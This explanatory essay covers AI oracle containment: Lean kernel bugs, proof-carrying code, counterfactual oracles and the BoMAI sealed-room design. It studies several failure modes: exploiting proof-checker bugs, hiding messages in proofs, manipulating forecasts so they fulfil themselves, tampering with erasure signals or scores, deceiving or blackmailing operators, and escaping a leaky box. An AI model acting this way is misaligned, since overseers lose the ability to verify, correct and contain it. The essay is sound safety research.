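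On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains why Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, accepted it. Lean gives every expression a type, such as "number" or "list of numbers", and the kernel checks that the types fit together. But when the kernel processed one complicated kind of definition, it dropped unused parameters without checking them. An expression of the wrong type could go undetected in one of them and lead to a contradiction. Since every statement follows from a contradiction, a hostile AI could have used the bug to "prove" any theorem its operators chose.

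The false proof also passed a slightly outdated version of nanoda, because of an unrelated bug. Kumar's file put the bad expression where the kernel didn't check it, in a form that nanoda accepted. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) adds that the kernel bug worked even against comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs.

Experts disagreed about whether a second checker is worth having. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (Machine Logic, 2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed. He compared a second checker to a spare car that you tow behind you and that breaks down along with the first. But de Moura, who created Lean, pointed out that the trick had needed two separate bugs. An OpenAI security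 model later found several more mistakes in the kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. So a second checker helps, though a hostile AI has every reason to look for two bugs that work together.

*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs that comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and the proof under Joachim Breitner's supervision. Lean's official kernel checked the proof, so a bug in the kernel could have let a flawed proof through. The compiler that turns con-leche into a runnable program could also introduce an error, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version in another programming language. The same compiler bug is very unlikely to affect both versions.

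In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says he has not yet seen an AI try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody asked it to. This is reassuring about current AI systems, but operators build a provability oracle in case their AI would try without being asked.

The bugs also show a drawback of destroying the proof. Three days after Kumar's file appeared, Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which exposed the kernel bug. He could do this only because he had the file. The oracle's operators would have burned it and continued to trust the green lamp. They could instead lock the unread file in a safe and test it again whenever somebody releases a better checker, though each test would give them one more bit.

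### When somebody reads the proof

Mathematicians usually want to know why a theorem is true, but a proof they read is a long message from the AI, and even a valid proof can contain anything the AI chooses to include. It could argue for its own release in the comments or in the names of intermediate results. A program could delete the comments and replace the names with numbers. The AI could still communicate through its choice of steps, which is harder to exploit but also harder to control. Adding a readable explanation would bring back all the risks of a written report.

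Bob's final objection is that the safe version isn't useful enough. He says that researchers in his field, the theory of safe AI, spend most of their time thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so the oracle would put them ahead by perhaps a month. If the AI suggested the theorems too, it would have "a rich output channel" for influencing the design of future AI systems. Bob is judging the oracle by whether it could save the world. Its green lamp might still be very useful to someone with a more ordinary problem, provided that the problem can be stated as a theorem.

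### Programs that come with proofs

Many software problems have solutions that a machine can check. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by feeding programs large numbers of unusual inputs.

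The team turned existing tests into theorems. Each is a claim that a test program will finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input smaller than 64 megabytes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). There are more than 2^500,000,000 such inputs, too many to test. The proofs came to about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), and in the process Claude found hundreds of bugs that the original tests had missed.

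The theorems apply to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux, and cover only the properties stated in them. Suppose the laboratory's AI supplied a program to sort the stability data, along with a proof that it never crashes. The program could still change a shelf life of 90 days to 900. The operators could prevent this by also requiring a proof that the output contains exactly the same figures as the input, sorted. They couldn't do the same for a program that predicts shelf lives, because nobody can write down in advance what the correct predictions are.

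### Provably safe systems

In 2023 the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposed extending this approach to AI in general. Their paper, *Provably safe systems*, starts from the observation that even a superintelligence can't do what is mathematically impossible. They want computers to run a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets requirements set by people. The computer scientists George Necula and Peter Lee developed this idea, called "proof-carrying code", in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro would build the rule into the hardware, so that an AI couldn't simply switch it off.

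Neural networks are hard to prove things about. Tegmark and Omohundro hoped that AI tools could extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, for which proofs would be much easier.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of the programme, argued in 2024 that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the world has been modelled correctly. Proving that a new molecule won't harm people, for example, would take a far more detailed model of the human body than anyone has. Supporters accept that they need a model. In a 2024 paper, David Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, listed three ingredients: a model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe, and a verifier that connects the two. They also allowed guarantees that hold only with a certain probability, which makes the programme more realistic, but the guarantee still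 depends on the model.

By late 2026, AI had made proofs much easier to produce, as Tegmark and Omohundro had predicted. Engineers once spent about 20 person-years verifying a single operating-system kernel, seL4. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that the bottleneck is now writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. Progress on verifying neural networks is harder to see. The October proofs cover conventional software, and no comparable proof covers Claude's behavior.

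### What the laboratory could ask for

Chemists can't answer "Which 20 should we make?" by proving a theorem. The axioms of set theory don't cover how a compound will behave in a warm storeroom, and chemists have no other list of axioms from which to prove it. But they could turn some parts of the problem into theorems.

| Part of the problem | What the AI could prove | What would remain uncertain |
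|---|---|---|
| Choosing the list | No other list scores higher on the chemists' own formula | Whether the formula favours the right compounds |
| Planning how to make a compound | The plan uses only approved ingredients and reactions | Whether the reactions work as expected |
| Reading the list safely | The receiving program accepts 20 compound numbers and nothing else | Whether the real computer matches the model |
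| Storing the compound | Nothing useful | Whether it turns into a poison |

The first row is more promising than it looks, because the chemists may want a list that stays within a budget and avoids compounds that are too similar. Finding the best of 3.4 × 10^41 possible lists can then be very hard. If the formula only added up a separate score for each compound, the chemists could sort the compounds themselves. The AI could do the harder search and prove that its list was the only one with the highest score, so it could only return that list or fail.

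The fourteenth compound might still be on that list, but only by bad luck. However, the chemists would have to write the scoring formula without help from the AI whose judgment they wanted.

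## Designs that give the AI no reason to influence its readers

The chemists could keep relying on the AI's judgment but try to change what it gains from its answers. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* calls this motivational control and argues that it has more room for improvement than locked rooms and short answers, which people already understand fairly well.

Two designs give the AI no reason to influence its readers. The counterfactual oracle earns rewards only for answers that nobody reads, while the boxed myopic AI stops earning rewards before its reader can leave the room.

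### Forecasts that cause what they predict

Suppose a regulator asks an AI how likely a bank is to fail this year. If nobody reads the forecast, the probability of failure is 0.10. If the public reads a forecast of p, nervous depositors withdraw their money and the probability rises to 0.10 + 0.85p. The regulator penalises the AI by squared error, so the AI loses (1 − p)² points if the bank fails and p² points if it survives.

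This kind of penalty usually rewards honesty. If the bank fails with probability q whatever the forecast, the AI's expected loss is:

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The AI can't change q(1 − q), so it does best by reporting p = q, which makes the other term zero. A scoring method that rewards honest forecasts in this way is called a proper scoring rule. But *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on these rules assumes the forecast doesn't affect the event, an assumption McCarthy stated in 1956.

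That assumption fails for the bank because its depositors make q depend on p. The AI can therefore also reduce q(1 − q) by making the outcome more certain. Its expected loss becomes 0.10 + 0.65p − 0.70p², which is lowest at p = 1.

| Forecast that people read | Chance that the bank then fails | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.100 |
| 10% | 18.5% | 0.158 |
| 67% | 67% | 0.222 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.050 |

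Only the 67% forecast is still correct after people have read it, and it scores worst of the four. The AI scores best by announcing that the bank is certain to fail, which raises the chance of failure from 10% to 95%. It has this incentive even if it has no wish to harm the bank. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) uses theory and simulations to show that proper scoring rules can reward this sort of manipulation.

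*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) traces the debate about forecasts that affect their own outcomes back to 1928, when the economist Oskar Morgenstern doubted that anyone could correctly predict social events in public. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and also Herbert Simon, answered by proving that a forecast can account for its own effect and still come true. For the bank, that forecast is 67%. The proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but gives a forecaster no reason to choose it.

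The laboratory is less exposed than the regulator, because a compound breaks down at the same rate whatever anyone predicts. But if the chemists reward the AI for correctly predicting which compounds will pass their tests, it can predict that the fourteenth compound will pass and then make that come true by persuading them to drop the six-month storage test.

### The counterfactual oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke, who also proposed the low-bandwidth oracle, suggested a way to remove this incentive without limiting the length of the answer. Their counterfactual oracle works like this:

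1. The operators ask about something that they can measure later, such as whether the bank fails.
2. The AI writes its answer.
3. A random signal decides whether to erase the answer. This might happen one time in 20.
4. If there is no erasure, the AI shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do the operators read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the AI for its accuracy.

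The reward is therefore:

R = I_E × S(F, o)

Here F is the outcome (1 if the bank fails, 0 if it doesn't), o is the AI's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule, such as −(F − o)². I_E is 1 if an erasure occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

After an erasure, the bank fails with probability 0.10, because nobody has read the answer. With one erasure in 20, the AI's expected reward for answering o is −[0.09 + (o − 0.10)²] ÷ 20, which is highest when o is 0.10. Answering 1.00 would raise its expected loss after an erasure from 0.09 to 0.90. The AI could still start a panic whenever people read its answer, but it would earn nothing by doing so.

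The AI also gains nothing by persuading a reader to release it, because its reward is already fixed at zero by the time anyone reads its message. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) illustrates this with a diagram of two worlds, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The AI's reward depends only on the world without readers, so the AI has no incentive to influence the world with them.

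The operators can also ask many questions at once and add up the scores. In a single run, the AI could forecast how each of the 1,000 compounds will behave in storage, giving an answer thousands of bits long. Reading that much output from a hostile AI would be reckless, but the length hardly matters if the AI really has no interest in influencing its readers.

The signal has to come after the answer. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* had already recommended waiting until the AI had answered before choosing which answers to test. Paul Christiano applied the idea to training in Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*. If the system can't predict which cases will count toward its training, it can't treat them differently.

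### Erasing before reading and burning afterwards

Erasure works because the AI has to choose its answer without knowing whether anyone will read it, and earns a reward only if nobody does. Burning the stick after someone has read the answer doesn't change what the AI gained by writing it.

The chemists could adapt their procedure fairly easily. When the AI has finished, an operator rolls a 20-sided die outside the locked room. Unless it lands on 20, the chemists read the answer as usual. If it does, the operator plugs the unread stick into a second sealed computer, which stores the forecasts and later compares them with measurements. At one answer a month, the laboratory would lose about one every 20 months.

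The counterfactual oracle design, which erases answers at random, helps only if the results are used to train the AI. If a laboratory installs a finished model that somebody else trained in the usual way, erasing its answers does not change the model's goals. The design is a way to produce an AI with safer motives, so it offers little protection from an AI that already has bad ones.

### What the chemists would have to measure

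According to Armstrong and O'Rourke, asking whether a medical treatment will work gets a useful answer only if people test the treatment after an erasure. The question "Which 20 should we make?" is unsuitable because no later measurement settles it. The chemists can ask "How much of the fourteenth compound will be left after six months at 25°C?" as long as they make some and store it.

The chemists also have to decide what to test without looking at the AI's answer. Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, stresses that the oracle must not influence whoever produces the correct answers for training. If the second computer told the chemists to test the 20 compounds that the AI rated highest, the AI's answer would again affect the world. The chemists should pick compounds at random instead. They needn't test all 1,000,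 because an AI that doesn't know which ones they will pick does best by giving an honest forecast for each.

If this worked as intended, the AI would gain by predicting that the fourteenth compound breaks down in a warm storeroom, and would gain nothing by hiding it. But it would have this incentive only for the quantities the chemists measure. If they score the AI on how much of the compound is left and never test what the rest has turned into, it has no reason to mention that 3% of the sample is now a poison.

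### Tampering with the signal or the score

Suppose the laboratory replaces the die with a random number generator on the sealed computer, and the AI learns to predict it. Whenever the AI foresees that there will be no erasure, it has no reason to be accurate, because its answer can't affect its reward. If it could also control the generator, it might prevent every erasure, because under the squared-error rule its reward is at most zero after an erasure and always zero without one.

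The AI might also attack the system that calculates its score. In the discussion of Wei Dai's post, Alex Turner objected that this is a physical system, and making it hard to hack runs into the same problems as boxing. Wei Dai thought the risk was much smaller than when people judge the answers, since the system only has to store a number and later subtract it from another one. That seems right, but he also identified a harder problem. Training might produce an AI that tries to match its answer to the measured outcome, and it could do this by changing the outcome. Operators need an AI that acts as if it had no influence over the outcome even when it has some, which Wei Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent".

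His post lists other dangers that erasure does not remove. For instance, an oracle might predict that a hostile government or another AI will one day control its scoring, and start giving answers that suit whoever it expects to be in control. He thought Armstrong and O'Rourke were wrong or misleading to describe their designs as "both safe and useful".

### More than one oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking a second oracle the same question when the first oracle's answer is erased, as a regulator will be tempted to do. If the first oracle predicts this second query, its best forecast will describe a world in which people have read the second oracle's answer, rather than a world without forecasts.

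Other people's oracles can cause the same trouble, as a commenter on Wei Dai's post pointed out. Suppose two regulators ask separate oracles about the same bank, and each erases one answer in 20, independently of the other. When one regulator erases an answer, the public still reads the other's 95% of the time. If both oracles give the same forecast x, it is accurate after an erasure only if:

x = 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.95 × x

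The solution is about 0.52, so each oracle would learn to forecast a 52% chance of failure for a bank that had only a 10% chance when left alone. This would happen without either oracle trying to manipulate anybody. The regulators could fix this by sharing one random signal, so that they always erase both answers together, but they would first have to know about each other.

### Whether training produces the intended motive

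All of this assumes an AI that pursues the reward in the formula, which good scores in training don't guarantee. In particular, the AI must care about its current answer and nothing later. Ofer, a commenter on Wei Dai's post, described a simple training method that would go wrong here. If the AI fails on a question, the method replaces all its internal numbers with random ones, and otherwise it leaves them alone. Although the method judges each answer separately, after a very long run the AI most likely to have survived is one that arranges to succeed every time, including by using one answer to make later questions easier.

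Developers don't train AI that way, and Christiano replied that most common methods are known to settle, at least roughly, on maximising the reward for each episode separately. Evan Hubinger was less reassured, because an AI that cares about the future in general might be simpler than one that stops caring at an artificial boundary, so training might find it first. Nobody in the discussion had evidence to settle the matter.

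### Accurate about the wrong world

Even an ideal counterfactual oracle gives the regulator a forecast that is wrong by the time anyone acts on it. Here it forecasts a 10% chance of failure, but once people read the forecast, the chance rises to 18.5%.

Armstrong and O'Rourke saw the same effect when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody read the prediction, a company earned a fixed amount. If people read it, the company earned 70% of that amount plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the fixed amount was 6 and people read a prediction of 6, the company earned 7.8. The network learned only from predictions that were erased before anyone read them. Its error on those fell to zero, but its error on the predictions that people read did not.

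Heitzig considers this a basic flaw. Anyone who asks what will happen "assuming I never learn this answer" makes that assumption false by reading the reply. The objection is fair when the oracle is used for public forecasts about banks, but much weaker when it is used for warnings. As *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes, people who ask about future risks want the predictions to turn out wrong because someone acted on them, and they need to know what would happen if nobody did. The objection hardly affects the laboratory, because a compound's chemistry is the same whether or not anyone reads the answer.

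*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* also proposes a version in which the operators can read every answer. Answers are erased only in the imaginary world that the AI uses for planning, so the AI works out the best answer for a case in which nobody reads it. The laboratory no longer loses one answer in 20, but the AI has to plan in the imaginary world even though its answers always affect the real one.

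### Rewarding forecasts that stay true

Another possibility is to reward the AI for being right after people have read its forecast, with a scoring rule under which causing a panic doesn't improve its score. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that, for questions with two possible outcomes, a scoring rule can make the AI's best answer arbitrarily close to one that stays true after people read it, provided that the forecast has only a limited effect on the outcome. No scoring rule can guarantee this for questions with more than two outcomes. In the paper's simulations, forecasts were often wrong by more than 5–10%.

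For the bank, one suitable rule pays the AI:

e^(100p) × [1 + 100(F − p)]

This proper scoring rule is so steep that a small exaggeration at the top of the scale greatly lowers the AI's score. The AI's best forecast is about 72%, after which the bank fails 71% of the time. The forecast is nearly honest, but it would still be a disaster for the depositors, whose bank had only a 10% chance of failing before anyone asked for a forecast.

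There may also be more than one self-fulfilling forecast. Heitzig gives the example of a founder who asks how likely her start-up is to succeed, when her investors will also see the answer. A forecast of 10% would scare them off and prove correct, while a forecast of 90% would attract enough money to prove correct as well. An oracle that can pick either forecast is choosing her chances of success, even if it never says anything false.

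Heitzig's solution stops the oracle from choosing among futures by having it report a set of probabilities instead of a single number. A fixed rule selects the smallest set that remains correct however readers narrow it down. In simple cases, this is the range from the forecast the oracle would make if nobody read it to the one where repeated questioning would settle. If the regulator kept announcing the latest figure and asking again, the answers would run 10%, 18.5%, 26% and so on up to 67%, so the oracle would report "between 10% and 67%". The solution is clever, though a regulator may not find so wide a range very helpful.

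Heitzig wrote partly for Scientist AI, a research programme led by Yoshua Bengio that aims to build AI systems which predict and explain but have no goals of their own. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes the programme's approach to training, which it calls consequence-invariant because training must not reward a prediction for its effects on the world. If several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, a separate part of the system chooses among them by explicit criteria that people can audit.

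*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* discusses the risk that training could accidentally produce a predictor with goals. The honest predictor at the end of training is safe under the stated conditions, but training might produce dangerous predictors before then.

### A sealed room with the operator inside

The counterfactual oracle works only for questions whose answers a machine can score. Often a person has to read an answer to judge it, which brings back the AI's incentive to influence the reader. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes BoMAI, or Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence, a design in which a person judges the answers but the outside world is meant to be irrelevant to the AI. "Myopic" means that the AI cares only about the reward it can earn in the current session, or episode.

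BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with an operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives it rewards between 0 and 1. While the door is shut, no information can leave. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode before the door moves, and the AI gets a reward of zero for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit.

The argument for safety is short:

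1. BoMAI chooses its actions only to earn reward in the current episode.
2. It can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves, which ends the episode.
3. By then it has received all the reward it will get for that episode.
4. So it gains nothing by affecting the outside world.

An ordinary reward-seeking AI might have reason to take over the laboratory, or the planet, so that nobody ever stopped rewarding it. BoMAI would not benefit from this, because any takeover would come after its last reward.

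### How BoMAI learns and plans

Cohen and colleagues specify the AI as an exact mathematical procedure, so they can prove things about it. In outline:

1. BoMAI starts with an enormous collection of possible models of the world. Each is a program that predicts what it will see and how much reward it will get. As evidence comes in, the models that predicted well become more probable.
2. At the start of an episode, it picks the single most probable model.
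3. It works out which course of action that model expects to earn the most total reward by the end of the episode, and follows it.
4. In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead, so that the AI can learn from them.

BoMAI hands an episode to the mentor with probability min(1, η × G), where G is how much information it expects to gain and η is a constant that the designers choose. It therefore asks for help often at first and less and less often later.

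Cohen and colleagues proved that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as its mentor would, while the probability of asking for help falls to zero. They had to assume that the AI's collection of models includes a true model of the world and a true model of the mentor. This is plausible only if the collection is vast, and the procedure is far too slow to run on any real computer. They acknowledge this and compare BoMAI to minimax, an impractical method for playing games perfectly that helped people design practical chess programs.

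### What "asymptotically unambitious" means

The short argument for safety has a gap, which Cohen and colleagues themselves point out. BoMAI doesn't start out knowing that the outside world is irrelevant, and it might never learn this from the evidence. It could believe that its reward is whatever the operator types, or whatever number ends up in the computer's memory. As long as nobody tampers with the memory, both beliefs lead to the same correct predictions. But an AI that held the second belief might try to trick the operator into going outside and arranging for somebody to change the number later.

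To prevent this, BoMAI assigns higher starting probabilities to models that need little memory during an episode. A model that uses ℓ cells of memory starts with a probability proportional to β^ℓ, where β is a number between 0 and 1. A model that needs ten extra cells starts out about 1,000 times less probable if β is one half, and ten billion times less probable if β is one tenth. A model that tracks only the room should need less memory than one that also tracks events outside.

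That last claim is an assumption, and the theorem depends on it. Cohen and colleagues call a model benign if the rewards it predicts don't depend on anything the AI causes outside the room during the episode. They assume that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory than the true one. The proof then goes roughly as follows:

1. In the long run, the model that BoMAI picks predicts the results of its own behaviour almost perfectly.
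2. If β is small enough, the chosen model eventually uses no more memory than the true one, with a probability close to 1.
3. By assumption, an accurate model that isn't benign would use more memory than that.
4. So from some episode onwards, BoMAI always plans with a benign model.

As β approaches zero, the probability that there is such an episode approaches 1. An AI that plans with a benign model has no incentive to change the outside world, which is what "unambitious" means here. "Asymptotically" means that the theorem guarantees this only eventually, with no bound on how many episodes it takes.

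Cohen and colleagues give an informal argument about the early period. BoMAI should learn very quickly that its rewards stop when the door opens, especially if the mentor demonstrates this. BoMAI should take much longer to learn enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but a laboratory using such a system would have to rely on this argument, not the theorem, for the first months.

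The evidence for the memory assumption is also thin. *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) compares successful AI players of ten simple simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. Players of more complicated tasks tended to use larger networks, ranging from 8 units wide for a pendulum to 1,600 for a walking robot. But these were different tasks, while the assumption is about modelling the same room with and without its surroundings. Cohen and colleagues say they don't claim to have settled the question.

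### What BoMAI might do to the operator

The theorem covers the AI's incentives to affect the world outside the room, but not its incentives to influence the operator inside, who decides the reward. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that BoMAI has an incentive to give convincing answers, and that these will be correct only as far as the operator can tell correct answers from wrong ones.

Before publication, Michael Cohen posted a version of the work to the Alignment Forum as *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* and offered prizes for criticism. He had described the AI as "benign", and Wei Dai objected that it would hack the operator's mind to give itself the maximum reward if it could. Cohen agreed that the theorem guaranteed nothing about what happened to the operator, and the published title uses "unambitious" instead.

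Wei Dai gave an example of how the door can make the answers worse. Suppose the operator describes symptoms and asks whether they need emergency treatment. If the true answer is yes, a truthful AI loses all its remaining reward, because the operator will rush out of the room. BoMAI therefore says no. As a partial remedy, Wei Dai suggested giving one total reward instead of a reward at every step, so that the AI no longer gains by keeping the operator in the room.

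Suppose one of the chemists is the operator and asks for 20 compounds. BoMAI isn't trying to poison anyone, so it won't search for a compound that spoils in a warm storeroom, as a hostile AI would, but it has no reason to avoid one either. If the fourteenth compound makes the list look better, BoMAI will include it. If the chemist would be happier to hear that the storage test is unnecessary, BoMAI will say so. The chemist then gives BoMAI a high reward, opens the door and makes the compound.

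Cohen and colleagues don't regard deception as a dangerous failure, because operators who discover a bad answer can adjust the set-up and try again. This makes sense for preventing human extinction, their main concern. It is less reassuring for a laboratory, where operators might discover a bad answer only after it has led to a warehouse worker being poisoned.

They take blackmail more seriously. BoMAI could threaten to cause harm outside unless the operator rewarded it. But it can affect the outside world only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by going home and doing nothing. This argument holds for an operator who knows about the threat, but not for one who has unknowingly agreed to do something harmful.

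Wei Dai also worried about side effects. To get high rewards, the AI might talk its operator into a world view that makes generosity towards it seem right, and the operator might then spread that view. Cohen thought such a catastrophe unlikely, because nothing in BoMAI's reward would push it towards one. Wei Dai replied that if the operators kept blocking one form of manipulation and trying again, they would be more likely to run into a catastrophic form eventually.

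Another commenter concluded that BoMAI would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator, since manipulation would be the easier way to earn the same reward. He suggested that this was the real source of its safety. If operators became too hard to manipulate, the AI might find it easier to break out of the room. Cohen disagreed and argued that the safety comes from the room, because an AI in a truly sealed room has nothing to gain outside it. Both thought a leaky room would be dangerous.

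### Making the answers correct as well as convincing

Cohen and colleagues suggest several ways to bring BoMAI's rewards closer to the truth. The simplest is for the operators to run another episode after receiving a proposal and ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. The chemists might learn about the storeroom this way. But Wei Dai pointed out that BoMAI would choose its criticism to sound convincing too, so the operators would need an argument against the criticism, then another against that, and so on.

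The 2021 paper therefore puts two AI systems in the sealed room to debate each other in front of the operator. One earns a reward if the operator's final answer is yes, and the other if it is no, so each gains by exposing the other's tricks. Both lose if the door opens early. This helps only if it is easier to expose a misleading argument than to make one. Wei Dai asked what the operator should do if one debater warned that reading the other's next message would be dangerous. Ignoring the warning might be a mistake, but if the operator obeyed it, the only debater that could rebut it would be unable to reply.

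The paper's other variant drops the operator's reward. At the end of the episode, the operator reads a description of some event and states a probability, c, that it will happen. The AI's score is log c if the event happens and log(1 − c) if it doesn't, so it gains by leaving the operator better informed. When BoMAI predicts the record of what happened, it treats that record as independent of its own actions, so it has no incentive to try to make events match the forecast.

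Suppose the question is whether the fourteenth compound will turn poisonous in storage, and there is a 90% chance that it will. BoMAI's expected score is about −4.1 if the chemist puts the probability at 1%, and about −0.3 if the chemist says 90%. BoMAI therefore has a strong reason to mention the danger, as long as it expects the question to come up.

Cohen had tried out a similar idea in the forum discussion and noticed how it could go wrong. With a crude scoring rule, the AI might advise the operator to predict that nothing will work, because most things don't. If someone asked it how to cure cancer, it might reply with a lesson in economics, because that would improve the operator's forecasts more. The sealed room is also still necessary, because without it the AI would have a reason to replace the operator with a better forecaster.

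For some tasks, the operators could keep people out of the room. Cohen's example is a machine that makes the protein described in the AI's answer, measures what the protein does and sets the reward accordingly. The chemists could build something similar for their compounds, with a storage test at 25°C inside the sealed room. BoMAI would then have nobody to persuade and would be rewarded for choosing compounds that last. But each episode would take at least six months, and during that time the AI could have the machine make any chemicals it asked for, including dangerous ones.
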